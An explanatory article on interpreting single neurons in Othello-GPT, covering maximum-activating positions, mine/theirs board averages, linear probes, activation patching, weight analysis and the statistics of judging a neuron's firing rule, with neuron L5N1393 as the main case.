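# Maximum-activating examples as evidence about single neurons in Othello-GPT

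## What is Othello-GPT, and what does one of its neurons compute?

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. It is a transformer, like the language models behind chatbots, but it is trained only on lists of Othello moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues built it for *Emergent World Representations* (2022) to test whether a network trained only on sequences forms an internal model of the process that produces them. It has since become a common test case in interpretability research, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. One way to study a neuron, one of the thousands of small computing units in the network, is to run the network on many inputs, collect those on which the neuron's output is highest, and look for what they share. These inputs are called maximum-activating examples. For Othello-GPT they are positions in games, and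 a short program can reconstruct the board at any point of a game, so anyone can check a guess about a neuron against the true state of every square.

### The flanking rule

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares, and Black moves first. To move, a player places a disc on an empty square so that it flanks at least one opposing disc. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* define flanking as bordering a row of one or more opposing discs with a disc of the player's own colour at each end. The row may run horizontally, vertically or diagonally. All flanked discs then flip to the player's colour. A player who cannot flank any discs forfeits the turn, and the game ends when neither player can move.

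Nanda (2023), in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, labels the squares A0 to H7. The letter gives the row, counting downwards, and the number gives the column, counting from zero at the left. Li and colleagues use the same letters but start their columns at one, so C0 in Nanda's notation is C1 in theirs. (Tournament notation differs from both, because there the letter stands for the column.) In Nanda's notation C0, D1 and E2 lie on a diagonal that starts at the left edge of the board and runs down and to the right:

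| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row C | blank | | |
| Row D | | theirs | |
| Row E | | | mine |

"Mine" and "theirs" are relative to the player about to move. A disc placed on C0 would flank the opposing disc on D1, because E2 already holds a disc of the mover's colour. C0 is therefore a legal move, regardless of the rest of the board.

Other lines can make the same move legal. The opposing discs might fill both D1 and E2, with the mover's own disc on F3, or the line might run along row C or down column 0. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, call each such arrangement a board pattern. They count 1,036 of them on the whole board, between 15 and 18 for each square. (C0 has 16.)

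### The network and its training

Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained the network to predict each move from the moves before it. They also trained a version on games between expert players, but the name Othello-GPT usually means the random-play version. The network is never given the rules, the colours of the discs or the layout of the board, so it has to learn even which squares are neighbours from the move lists.

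Each move enters the network as a token, an item from a fixed vocabulary. Nanda counts 61 tokens, one for each of the 60 squares where a player can put a disc and one for passing. A full game has 60 moves, and the network takes in the first 59. After each of them, it produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token as the next move. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Moves in the training games were chosen at random from the legal ones, so the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability. The network comes close to this. In the games Nanda looked at, legal moves had a log-probability of about −2 and illegal ones about −11, which corresponds to roughly 14% for each legal move and less than 0.002% for each illegal one.

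Li and colleagues tested the network on new games and found that its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memory of the training games cannot explain this. When they removed every game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of the game tree, and retrained the network, the error rate on the ordinary test games was still only 0.02%. A stricter measure is the total probability the network gives to illegal moves, even when its top choice is legal. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) averaged this total over 1,000 games and found that it grows as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

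Inside, the network has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7. For every move in the sequence it keeps a vector of 512 numbers, the residual stream, which at first represents little more than the move itself. Each layer then adds to that vector twice. The first addition comes from eight attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves. The second comes from a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on the vector of each move separately. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write the two steps for layer l as follows, where Att stands for the output of one attention head:

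x_mid = x_l + Σ Att(x_l)

x_(l+1) = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After layer 7, a final matrix converts the vector into logits. Every component reads the residual stream and adds to it, so later layers can read what earlier layers added.

The neurons are the hidden units of the MLPs. Each layer has 2,048, for a total of 16,384, and their weights make up about two thirds of the network's 25.3 million parameters.

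### The computation of one neuron

A neuron turns the vector x, the residual stream as it stands when the MLP reads it, into a single number a, its activation:

a = GELU(w_in · LN(x) + b)

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size so that the neuron responds to its direction and hardly at all to its length. The input weights w_in are a vector of 512 numbers learned in training. The dot product w_in · LN(x) multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when they point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite ones. The bias b is one more number learned in training, and it acts as a threshold. If it is strongly negative, the neuron stays inactive unless the dot product is large.

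GELU is the fixed curve GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*). For large positive z the curve returns almost exactly z, and for large negative z it returns almost zero. Between the two it dips slightly below zero, to a minimum of about −0.17, so an activation can be slightly negative but has no upper limit. When researchers say that a neuron fires, they mean that its activation is clearly above zero.

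The neuron then adds a · w_out to the residual stream. The output weights w_out are another 512 numbers, also the same for every input, so the neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation a. One neuron has 1,025 parameters: 512 input weights, 512 output weights and the bias. It computes one activation per move, so a game produces 59 activations.

### How the network stores the board

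The formula does not specify what information the residual stream contains for the input weights to match. Researchers study this with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one fact, such as the state of square D1, from the residual stream at one layer. It has a vector of 512 weights for each possible answer and picks the answer whose vector has the largest dot product with the stream. If the probe is accurate on new games, the fact corresponds to a direction in the stream, and a neuron can also detect it with one dot product.

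Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Their linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer. Non-linear probes, which have a hidden layer, brought the error down to 1.7%, so they concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form. Nanda was sceptical because a powerful probe may do part of the computing itself. The behaviour of one neuron, L5N1393 (number 1393 in layer 5, both counted from zero), led Nanda to suspect that black and white were the wrong categories. The network plays both sides, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move.

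The choice of categories makes such a difference because a linear probe can only form weighted sums, and a disc's colour is a product of two other quantities. Let r be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is theirs, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour, +1 for black and −1 for white, is then r · t. If the residual stream holds r and t as separate directions, a weight on r that gives the right colour on Black's turns gives the wrong one on White's. A non-linear probe can compute the product, and Nanda conjectures that Li and colleagues' probes had learned to do so.

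Linear probes work almost perfectly when the categories are mine, theirs and empty. Nanda and colleagues measured an accuracy of 99.6% at layer 6, where a linear probe for black and white reached only about 75%. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeats the comparison on the same network and finds 98.6% and 74.5%. It also compares the probes with a baseline that uses the players' disc placements but ignores all flips. The black/white probe does worse than this baseline, so its accuracy is not evidence that the network tracks flips. The mine/theirs probe closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling.

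A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Nanda and colleagues changed the residual stream along the probe's directions, for example to switch one square from "theirs" to "mine". They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test cases, the unedited network made an average of 2.72 errors, counting both legal moves it missed and illegal moves it predicted. The edit reduced the average to 0.10, which shows that the later layers use these directions to predict moves.

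Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe the network's whole computation as two steps, first working out the board and then deriving the legal moves from it. Lin and colleagues place the switch between these steps around layer 5, without a sharp boundary. The two-step description fits the opening and the middle of the game best. Nanda and colleagues found that towards the end of the game, the correct moves often emerge in an earlier layer than the complete board does, so the network probably has some shortcut for nearly full boards.

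A neuron in layer 5 could therefore test for a board pattern. Suppose its input weights combine the probe's directions for C0 blank, D1 theirs and E2 mine. With invented numbers, say each condition adds 2 to the dot product when it holds and 0 when it fails, and the bias is −5. If all three hold, the sum is 1 and the activation is 0.84. If only two hold, the sum is −1 and the activation is −0.16, and with one or none the activation is practically zero. The neuron therefore fires only when all three conditions hold, which is a logical AND. Real neurons are less clear-cut, because a failed condition can also subtract from the sum and because the input weights also respond to things in the stream other than the board.

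### Two meanings of a neuron's function

Such a neuron has a firing condition, which is the set of positions in which its activation is high, and an effect, which is the change in the network's moves that follows from its firing. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a neuron's input weights determine which inputs activate it, while its output weights determine what happens downstream.

A neuron can affect the model's output directly and indirectly. What it adds to the residual stream raises or lowers certain logits directly through the final matrix. It also changes the input to neurons and attention heads in later layers, which can change their outputs. A neuron in layer 5 has two more layers after it, and its indirect effect may be larger than its direct one.

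The formula does not tie w_out to w_in, so a neuron's firing condition does not determine its effect. A neuron that fires when a line of discs makes C0 legal need not raise the logit of C0. Lin and colleagues found neurons in the last layer that fire on board patterns and lower the score of the move that the pattern makes legal. Positions on which a neuron fires strongly are evidence about its firing condition. To learn its effect, a researcher has to look at the output weights or alter the activation and see how the model's predicted moves change.

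A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to only one feature, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. A neuron that fired only on the line C0, D1, E2 would be monosemantic, but it would be polysemantic if it also fired whenever some distant corner was empty. The distinction depends on what counts as one feature. Many of the neurons that Lin and colleagues describe fire on any of several patterns that all make the same move legal, and one can count these patterns as several features or as a single feature, "this move is legal".

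Gurnee and colleagues treat it as well known that language models have polysemantic neurons. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network that needs more features than it has neurons or dimensions stores them in overlapping combinations. Nanda was unsure how far this applies to Othello-GPT. The board takes up about a quarter of the model's 512 dimensions, and the possible lines of discs give it a great many specific features to represent. But the model may also be much larger than the task requires, in which case it could use a separate neuron for each important feature.

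## How are a neuron's strongest positions found and summarised?

Researchers first studied neurons through the inputs that activate them most in image networks. Nanda later built Neuroscope, a website that collects such inputs for language models. For each neuron in 25 models, it shows the 20 passages of text that activate the neuron most (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023, *DeepDecipher*). Each passage is 1,024 tokens long, and for some models the search covered 9 billion tokens. Neuronpedia, a newer site of this kind, listed 8.6 million neurons from nine models in November 2026.

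Othello-GPT's inputs are lists of moves, which Nanda found much harder to compare than passages of text. A reader can often see a word or topic that 20 passages share, but a move such as C5 shows only where a player put a disc, not which discs it flipped. A disc placed on move 5 may have changed colour several times by move 30. Different sequences of moves can also lead to the same position, so two lists may look unrelated even though both produce the same line of discs. Nanda made the most progress by comparing the boards instead.

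### From activations to an average board

The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the network on a batch of games. With 100 games and 59 activations per game, this gives 5,900 positions.
2. Store the neuron's activation at every move, together with the game and the move number.
3. Sort the positions by activation and keep the highest, for example the top ten or the top 1%.
4. Replay each game up to the chosen move to rebuild the board.
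5. Convert black and white into mine and theirs, as seen by the player about to move.
6. Average the boards square by square.

The first two steps cover all neurons at once. For 5,900 positions and 16,384 neurons, they require storing about 97 million numbers, which take less than 400 megabytes.

For step 5, let c_i(q) be the colour of square q in position i: +1 for black, −1 for white and 0 for blank. Let t_i be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The state of the square from the mover's point of view is then

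s_i(q) = t_i · c_i(q)

which is +1 for mine, −1 for theirs and 0 for blank. In a game without passes the players alternate, so this amounts to reversing the signs on every other board. The average over the k strongest positions is

M(q) = (1/k) Σ s_i(q)

Step 5 matters because, as Nanda noticed early on, some neurons fire on every other move, on Black's turns in one game and on White's in another. If a neuron responds to an opponent's disc on some square, that disc is white in some of the neuron's strongest positions and black in others, so the raw colours average close to zero.

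Suppose the five strongest positions of an invented neuron look like this on five of the 64 squares:

| Square | 1 (Black to move) | 2 (White) | 3 (White) | 4 (Black) | 5 (White) | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | blank | blank | blank | blank | blank | 0 |
| F2 | theirs | theirs | theirs | theirs | theirs | −1 |
| F3 | mine | mine | mine | mine | mine | +1 |
| C5 | mine | theirs | blank | theirs | mine | 0 |
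| G6 | mine | blank | theirs | theirs | blank | −0.2 |

F2 and F3 stand out. They would not stand out in raw colours, because F2 has a white disc in positions 1 and 4 and a black disc in the other three, so its average is only 0.2.

Averages of zero are harder to interpret. F1 and C5 both average zero, but F1 is blank in all five positions, while C5 is mine in two, theirs in two and blank in one. F1 is part of the pattern because the discs on F2 and F3 make it a legal move. C5 is probably unrelated to the pattern.

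### The share of filled squares

A second average removes the ambiguity. It ignores who owns a disc and gives the share of positions in which the square is filled:

F(q) = (1/k) Σ |s_i(q)|

In the example, F is 0 for F1 and 0.8 for C5. Together, the two averages determine how often each square is mine, theirs or blank. A square is mine in (F + M)/2 of the positions, theirs in (F − M)/2 and blank in 1 − F. For C5, these shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

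Nanda used both averages. For some neurons in layers 5 and 6, the balance of mine and theirs was clearer. In layers 3 and 4, the share of filled squares gave interesting results. Many of the layer 4 neurons Nanda looked at had top 1% positions in which one particular square was empty and some of its neighbours were filled.

Nanda doubted that the network needs these neurons to work out which squares are blank, because a square is blank exactly when nobody has played on it, and a single attention layer can probably check that. The output weights of the layer 4 neurons whose activations vary most lined up with the probe's directions for "blank", but even more closely with the vectors in the final matrix that raise the logits of moves on those squares. The neurons may be part of a rough early test of legality, since an empty square with filled neighbours is also a candidate for a legal move,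 but Nanda did not study them closely enough to establish whether they play this role.

Neither average shows which squares occur together. Suppose a neuron fires on either of two lines that make F1 legal, one running along row F through F2 and the other down column 1 through G1. If half of its strongest positions contain one line and half the other, F2 and G1 may both average about −0.5. They would average the same if half contained both lines and the rest contained neither. A researcher has to look at individual boards or count combinations of squares to tell these cases apart.

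### What the board does not show

Some neurons respond to events that can't be identified from the board alone. Nanda suggests also recording the move number, the square just played, the discs just flipped and how often they have flipped so far.

Layer 0 shows why the square just played is worth counting. According to *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, this layer appears to have, for each of the 60 playable squares, exactly one neuron that fires when a player has just moved there. For B3 it is L0N1442. In all of this neuron's strongest positions, B3 is "theirs", because the player who has just moved is the opponent of the player about to move. The average board therefore suggests that the neuron detects any opposing disc on B3, which is much more common than a move there on the previous turn. Counting the latest moves shows that B3 had just been played in every one of these positions.

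L1N421, a neuron in layer 1, responds to both the latest move and the board. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* examines it in 50 games. In 44 of them, it fires when a player has just played A4. B4 and C4, the next two squares down the column, are both filled in all 44, so F is exactly 1 for each. In the other six games, B4 or C4 is blank and the neuron doesn't fire after A4. When it fires, the two squares usually hold opposing discs, but B4 is mine in two games and C4 in seven, which makes M −0.91 and −0.68. The neuron fires whoever owns the discs, as long as neither square is blank, but a reader who saw only M might conclude that it prefers opposing discs there.

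### How many games are enough?

Nanda expected to need thousands or millions of games, but 100 games and the top 1% of moves were enough for exploring. For L5N1393, 50 games, or about 3,000 positions, produced a clear pattern.

So small a sample works only for patterns that are fairly common. A rough calculation shows how quickly they become rare. After n moves, n of the 60 playable squares are filled, and n averages 30 over the 59 positions of a game, so a typical playable square is blank half of the time. Assume that it is mine and theirs a quarter of the time each, and that squares are independent. A line of blank, theirs, mine then has a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/32, and every further opposing disc divides this by four:

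| Squares in the line | Probability | Expected cases in 3,000 positions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 32 | 94 |
| 4 | 1 in 128 | 23 |
| 5 | 1 in 512 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 in 2,048 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 1 in 8,192 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 1 in 32,768 | 0.1 |

Squares are not independent. One move can turn a whole row the same colour, so long lines are probably more common than independence would imply. Even so, as Nanda warns, a sample of 50 games may contain no example of a rare pattern. If a pattern occurs once in 10,000 positions, there is about a 74% chance that the roughly 3,000 positions in those games contain none. To expect 30 examples, a researcher would need 300,000 positions, or about 5,100 games.

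### Choosing the cut-off

The top 1% is chosen by rank, so it always contains the same number of positions, however many the neuron fires on. Suppose a neuron responds to a pattern that occurs only three times in 3,000 positions. The top 30 then contain three positions with the pattern and 27 where the neuron is barely active, so an opposing disc that belongs to the pattern may average only about −0.1. If another neuron fires on 150 positions, the top 30 are the strongest fifth of these, and they may share details that the other 120 lack. Listing the activations next to the boards makes both problems easier to notice.

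A stricter cut-off leaves fewer boards to average, which makes chance patterns more likely. If a square is always filled and equally likely to be mine or theirs, its average over k independent positions has a standard deviation of 1/√k, which is 0.18 for 30 positions and 0.32 for ten. An average of −0.5 is therefore unlikely to arise by chance with 30 positions but unremarkable with ten. Because the board has 64 squares, about three can be expected to lie more than two standard deviations from their usual value even when the neuron responds to none of them.

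These figures assume that the positions are independent, but positions from the same game are not. A line of discs can survive for many moves, and a neuron that responds to it may fire on every other move while it lasts. If the 30 strongest positions come from only six games, the sample is closer to six examples than to 30. Anything that stayed the same in those games, such as a disc in a distant corner, will look like part of the pattern. One remedy is to keep only the strongest position from each game. Neuroscope similarly ranks whole passages rather than single tokens. This remedy requires a larger batch of games, because 50 games then supply at most 50 positions, some of which will be weak.

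### Subtracting the usual board

Some squares look striking on every average board. The four central squares are never blank, and corners tend to stay blank until late in the game. To see what is particular to a neuron, a researcher can subtract each square's average over all positions in the sample:

ΔM(q) = M_top(q) − M_all(q)

ΔF(q) = F_top(q) − F_all(q)

Suppose corner A0 is filled in 10% of the strongest positions and 20% of all positions, while square F1 is filled in none of the strongest positions and 50% of all positions. The differences are −0.1 and −0.5, so only F1 stands out. The strongest positions alone would suggest that strong activation requires both squares to be blank.

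The usual value of M is not zero either, because the opponent has just moved, adding one disc and flipping at least one more. After Black's first move, for example, White is about to play with one disc against four, and White's reply makes it three against three. The opponent's lead is 3 in the first position and 0 in the second. In a game without passes, the leads in two successive positions always add up to at least 3, so the player about to move is on average at least 1.5 discs behind. This bias is small when spread over 64 squares, but it favours "theirs" for every neuron.

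Subtracting the sample average does not fully correct for how far the game has progressed. If a neuron fires only around move 50, about 83% of the playable squares are filled in its strongest positions, compared with 50% in the whole sample. ΔF is then about +0.33 for a typical square, and the neuron seems to respond to discs all over the board. A fairer comparison uses other positions with the same move numbers. Some researchers leave out the start and end of the game. Nanda trained the probes without the first and last five moves because the network behaved oddly there. On the first move, the norm of the residual stream was about 20 times as large as on any other.

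The games should also resemble those in the training data, since a different source of games can change which patterns appear at the top.

### OthelloScope

Apart Research's *OthelloScope*, which began as an entry in an interpretability hackathon, is a website that applies the idea of Neuroscope to Othello-GPT and gives each neuron its own page. According to *Understand the interpretation of Othello*, each page shows which positions activate the neuron, how it separates mine from theirs and blank squares from filled ones, and how it affects the logits for moves to the 60 playable squares. The site ranks neurons by the variance of their activations, so those that react very differently to different positions come first.

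The studies of L0N1442 and L1N421 both used these pages to check their rules on the same 50 games. The pages also show where a neuron doesn't activate, which is how the six exceptions for L1N421 were found. Rules are easy to check in the first layers because they concern which squares players have used and in what order, which a reader can see in the list of moves. A neuron in layer 5 may depend on who owns a disc after many flips, so a reader needs the rebuilt boards to check its rule.

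## What did the strongest positions show about neuron 1393 in layer 5?

Nanda found L5N1393 with a patching experiment while looking for the parts of the network that affect one particular move. Nanda then collected the positions on which the neuron fires most strongly to find out what it responds to.

### Finding the neuron by patching

In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one detail, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. Good pairs are hard to find in Othello, because every input has to be a legal game and changing an early move usually changes the whole board afterwards. Nanda therefore took the first 30 moves of an arbitrary game and changed only the last one, from H0 to G0. C0 was a legal move for the next player after H0 but not after G0. Researchers call the original run, which ends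 in H0, the clean run and the altered one the corrupted run.

The outcome was the logit of C0, rescaled so that 0 is its value in the corrupted run and 1 its value in the clean run:

R = (L_patched − L_corrupted) / (L_clean − L_corrupted)

Suppose the logit is 10 in the clean run and 2 in the corrupted run. If copying one clean activation into the corrupted run raises the logit from 2 to 8, R is 6/8, or 75%.

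Nanda first looked at whole layers and found that the MLPs in layers 0, 5 and 6 made a large difference, the MLP in layer 4 and the attention heads in layer 7 made a small one, and the other components made almost none. Nanda then compared how much each neuron added directly to the C0 logit in the two runs. Only about ten neurons differed much, and two of them, both in layer 7, almost cancelled out (+2.43 and −2.47).

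Patching all 16,384 neurons one at a time would have taken too long, so Nanda patched those whose activations differed most between the clean and corrupted runs. Copying a neuron's clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that neuron is enough to restore the C0 logit. Several neurons had a clear effect, and L5N1393 alone recovered about 75% of the logit. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the neuron is necessary. No single neuron was, although the layer 7 neurons made some difference.

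A neuron can be nearly sufficient without being necessary if other neurons do the same job. Li and colleagues trained the network with dropout, which sets random parts of the computation to zero during training, and Nanda suspects that this made the network more redundant. A researcher would have to remove several similar neurons at once to test whether the network needs them as a group.

The 75% is not L5N1393's share of the clean logit either, because the neuron's direct contribution to C0 was considerably smaller than the effect of patching it. Much of the recovery came through later layers. In each of the two ordinary runs, a single layer 7 neuron strongly lowered the logit. In the patched run, these negative contributions were much weaker, and some layer 6 neurons also changed. Nanda guessed that layer 7 was compensating for a missing component, as it might have learned to do under dropout.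 If so, part of the recovery comes from a reaction that occurs in neither ordinary run.

These results all come from one position in one game. They are good evidence that L5N1393 can affect C0, but they don't show in which other positions the neuron fires.

### The 30 strongest positions

Nanda had already run the network on 50 games, about 3,000 positions, and picked out the 30 on which L5N1393 was most active. Some of these boards had a black disc on D1 and a white one on E2, while others had the colours reversed. A plot of the activations by game and move showed that the neuron fired on alternate moves within a game, on Black's turns in some games and on White's in others.

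Both observations follow if the neuron responds to D1 being "theirs" and E2 being "mine". While D1 stays white and E2 stays black, it would fire only on Black's turns. With the colours reversed, it would fire only on White's turns.

After Nanda reversed the signs on every other board, the average showed that D1 was theirs and E2 was mine in all 30 positions. The average alone cannot confirm that C0 was blank, so Nanda also computed how often each square was filled.

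Nanda was already paying attention to C0 and D1 before looking at the boards, because the neuron's output weights raise the logits of moves there. This makes it less likely that the pattern is an accident of searching 64 squares, but it also made a different pattern elsewhere on the board easier to overlook.

The pattern also fits the patching experiment. A disc on G0 can flip E2, because both squares lie on the diagonal G0, F1, E2, D3. A disc on H0 cannot reach D1 or E2 along any line. Most likely, then, E2 was the mover's own disc after H0, and G0 flipped it. That would leave the line from C0 with opposing discs on both D1 and E2 and no disc of the mover's own to close it. L5N1393 would fire in the clean run but not in the corrupted one, a difference that patching can detect.

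### From one neuron to a probe

Nanda looked briefly at a few other neurons and found some whose average boards also became clear only after he reversed the signs. This suggested that the network stores discs relative to whose turn it is, and that linear probes had failed because they were trained to label discs as black or white. Nanda first thought of the two categories as the previous and the next player. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah suggested "mine" and "theirs".

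Nanda then trained linear probes without first checking the idea on more neurons, which would have been more cautious. One probe was trained on Black's turns and one on White's, both using the residual stream after layer 6. The player to move has the same colour throughout each set, so the boards did not need relabelling. Both probes worked almost perfectly. Their learned directions were nearly opposite, and the probe from Black's turns also worked on White's turns when its labels were swapped, though less well in the corners.

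The probe was a demanding test of an idea that came from 30 positions, because L5N1393 had suggested something about only two squares and the probe could have failed on the other 62. The probe confirmed the general idea that the network distinguishes "mine" from "theirs", but it would have worked just as well if L5N1393 responded to some other feature of those 30 boards.

### Reading the input weights

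The probe also lets a researcher study the neuron without using its activations. The neuron's input weights and each of the probe's directions are vectors of 512 numbers, so the researcher can compare them directly.

For each square, Nanda's probe has three vectors: v_blank, v_black and v_white. Only the differences between them affect the probe's answer, so two directions are enough. On Black's turns, these are

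mine = v_black − v_white

blank = v_blank − ½ v_black − ½ v_white

Nanda considered the formula for "blank" a workable choice with no deeper justification. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors align regardless of their lengths:

cos(w_in, d) = (w_in · d) / (‖w_in‖ ‖d‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. A positive value for a square's "mine" direction means a disc there belonging to the player to move pushes the activation up, and a negative value means an opponent's disc does.

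In 512 dimensions, two random vectors have a cosine similarity of 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or 0.044. There are 64 directions for "mine" and 60 for "blank" (the central squares are never blank), and the largest of 124 random values would typically be about 0.12 in absolute value. A value well above that is unlikely to be noise, but the direction may still account for only a small part of the neuron's weights. Some layer 3 neurons have output weights with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to a "mine" direction. Nanda found this striking but warned that other things could be going on, since that similarity accounts for only 9% of the vector's squared length.

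For L5N1393, the squares that stand out are C0, D1 and E2, with signs that correspond to blank, theirs and mine. The same line appears in the 30 strongest positions. A neuron could plausibly detect this line, since Singh and colleagues found other neurons in this network that respond when a diagonal move becomes legal. Nanda had also chosen L5N1393 because of the patching result, before the probe existed. Tidy weights would have been much weaker evidence if Nanda had searched thousands of neurons to find them.

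### How much of the neuron the probe covers

Nanda also calculated how much of the input weights the probe accounts for. If P w_in is the part of the vector that some combination of the probe's directions can reproduce, the usual measure is

share = ‖P w_in‖² / ‖w_in‖²

The share for L5N1393 is 64%. A random vector would have a share of about 24%, because the 124 directions span 124 of the 512 dimensions. The neuron therefore depends on the board far more than expected by chance.

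The other 36% of the input weights' squared length is not negligible. The part of the weight vector outside the probe's subspace is 0.6 times as long as the whole vector, compared with 0.8 for the part inside. The outside part could respond to the move number, the latest move or something nobody has identified. The 64% inside the subspace covers all the squares on the board, so C0, D1 and E2 probably account for less than that.

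Cosine similarities do not show how the conditions combine, either. In the invented example of a neuron for this line, each condition added 2 to the dot product and the bias was −5, so the neuron fired only if all three held. With the same input weights and a bias of −3, two conditions would be enough:

| Conditions that hold | Activation with bias −5 | Activation with bias −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.84 | 3.00 |
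| 2 | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.16 |

The strongest positions would look the same in both cases. By the earlier rough estimate, about 94 in 3,000 positions have the full line, more than enough to fill the top 30. All 30 would have all three squares in the right state, even if the neuron also fired on hundreds of boards with only two. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to look at the neuron's weaker activations.

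### Forming a guess and testing one

With L5N1393, the positions came first and the weights second. For people starting out with Othello-GPT, Nanda suggests the opposite order:

1. Choose a square, such as D7, and find neurons whose input weights have a high cosine similarity with its "mine" direction.
2. Compare one of these neurons with the probe's directions for all the other squares, and guess what it responds to.
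3. Find its ten strongest positions in 50 games and check the guess.

In this recipe the researcher names the pattern before seeing the positions, so the positions test it. In his own study of L5N1393, Nanda got the idea from the positions, which makes a chance match more likely because there are so many patterns to choose from. There are about 205,000 ways to pick three of the 60 playable squares and make one blank, one theirs and one mine. In the rough model that treats squares as independent, each of these combinations appears in one position out of 32. Suppose the ten strongest positions come from only three games and amount to three independent examples. About six combinations would then appear in all of them by chance, while a combination named in advance would have a 1 in 32,768 chance of doing so.

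Knowing the rules of Othello reduces this problem. Only 304 lines of three squares can make a move legal, and the probability that any of them appears in three independent positions by chance is about 1%. A straight line next to a square whose logit the neuron raises is therefore a much better candidate than three scattered squares. More data helps even more, because with ten independent positions even the full search would almost never find a false pattern.

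The recipe also has a selection effect, because step 1 picks neurons whose weights match one square. Even if all the weights were random, the best match among a layer's 2,048 neurons would have a cosine similarity of about 0.15, so a match on D7 is partly a result of the search. The other squares in the guess are more informative because the search did not select for them.

Running the model can also prove a guess from the weights wrong. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) gives an example from OLMo-7B, an open language model whose neurons each have two sets of input weights and multiply the two resulting numbers. For one neuron in the last layer, the two sets were very similar, so Gerstner and Schütze expected the numbers to usually have the same sign and the activation to be positive. But when they ran the model on about 20 million tokens of text, the first number was positive and the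 second negative in 67.7% of the activations, which made those activations negative. A neuron in Othello-GPT has only one set of input weights, so a guess about it cannot fail in this way. Still, its weights show only which directions raise the activation, not how often the residual stream points in them.

The first guess about L1N421 changed when it was tested on more games. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* started from a single move in a single game, where this neuron helped to switch C4 from undecided to "theirs". The case study traced the neuron's input to a layer 0 neuron that fires when a player has just moved to A4, which suggested that a move to A4 marks the squares below it as theirs. A check on 50 games then found six in which B4 or C4 was blank and L1N421 did not fire, so the revised rule requires both squares to be filled.

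In the six exceptions, the first rule predicted firing but the neuron stayed inactive, so these positions could not have appeared among its strongest. The revised rule came from the same 50 games, so its perfect score on them does not test it. Another layer 0 neuron, L0N377, provides better support. It lowers the input to L1N421 and fires in exactly the five games where B4 was still blank when a player moved to A4, which explains how the network could apply that part of the rule. The remaining exception, where C4 was blank, has no such explanation yet.

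### What ten matches prove

Suppose a researcher predicts from the weights that L5N1393 responds to the line C0 blank, D1 theirs, E2 mine, and then finds the full line in all of the neuron's ten strongest positions. If the neuron were unrelated to the line, the probability of this would be (1/32)^10, or about 1 in 10^15, which is too small for chance to be a serious explanation.

Other rules are harder to exclude. The neuron might respond whenever C0 is a legal move, or whenever D1 is theirs and E2 is mine, whatever stands on C0. Every position with this line also fits both of these broader rules, so a researcher who had predicted either one would also have counted ten matches out of ten.

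How strongly the matches count against a rival rule depends on how probable they would be if that rule were true. C0 can become legal through 16 different patterns. In the rough model, about 19% of the positions where C0 is legal contain the short diagonal line, so a neuron that responded equally to all 16 patterns would be very unlikely to show this one ten times in a row. The table gives the probability of a perfect match under several rules, for ten independent positions and for ten that amount to only three because they come from a few games:

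| What the neuron responds to | Ten independent positions | Three independent positions |
|---|---|---|
| Something unrelated to the line | 1 in 10^15 | 1 in 32,768 |
| Any line that makes C0 legal, all equally | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 140 |
| Any line that makes C0 legal, but this one most | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| D1 theirs and E2 mine, if C0 is blank in 50% of such positions | 0.1% | 13% |
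| D1 theirs and E2 mine, if C0 is blank in 90% of such positions | 35% | 73% |
| This line together with some further condition | 100% | 100% |

The strongest positions are still consistent with the rule "C0 is legal" if the neuron fires most strongly on one of the 16 patterns. This is plausible, since Lin and colleagues found many neurons that fire on any of several patterns for the same move. For example, if L5N1393 had an activation of 3 on the diagonal and 1 on the other lines, its strongest positions would contain only the diagonal.

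The rule without the blank condition could still be right if C0 is usually blank when D1 is theirs and E2 is mine. That could happen if this arrangement is most common early in the game, before anyone has moved to the edge. The right baseline is therefore how often C0 is blank in positions where D1 is theirs and E2 is mine, not in all positions.

In Bayesian terms, evidence changes the odds between two rules by the ratio of the probabilities they give to it:

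new odds = old odds × P(ten matches | rule 1) / P(ten matches | rule 2)

If both rules make ten matches certain, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between the rules don't change. More such matches wouldn't change them either.

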